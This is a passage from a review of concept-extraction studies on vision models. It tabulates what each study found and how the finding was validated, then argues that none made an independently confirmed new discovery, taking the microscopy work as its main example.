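| *Discover-then-Name* | objects, colours, scenes | yes | study participants judged images and names |
| Fel and colleagues | edges, depth cues, "Elsewhere" concepts | all but the last | the authors altered and masked images |
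| Thasarathan and colleagues | concepts common to three models | yes | the authors compared activity across models |
| Donhauser and colleagues | cell types, effects of altered genes | yes | the authors used experimental labels, and an expert labelled 124 cells |
| Choi and Lim | biases in datasets | on benchmarks, yes; in ImageNet and SUN397, apparently not | the authors used benchmark labels and example images |
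| Pahuja and colleagues | visible traits of insects and spiders | familiar kinds of trait | three experts rated samples of descriptions |

None of these studies reports a finding about the natural world that was new to its field and that outside researchers then confirmed. The "Elsewhere" concepts and the unannotated biases come closest to being new, but they are findings about a model and about collections of photographs, respectively. Only the researchers who made each claim checked it.

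The microscopy study had the best chance of making a biological discovery, because its images contain effects that even experts find hard to see, but its labels could only confirm the effects of known interventions. A new finding would need a prediction that can be tested on fresh cells, for example that disabling a gene with no known role in cell adhesion produces the same isolated cells. Donhauser and colleagues describe discovering unknown biology as a possible use of their method and do not claim to have done it.
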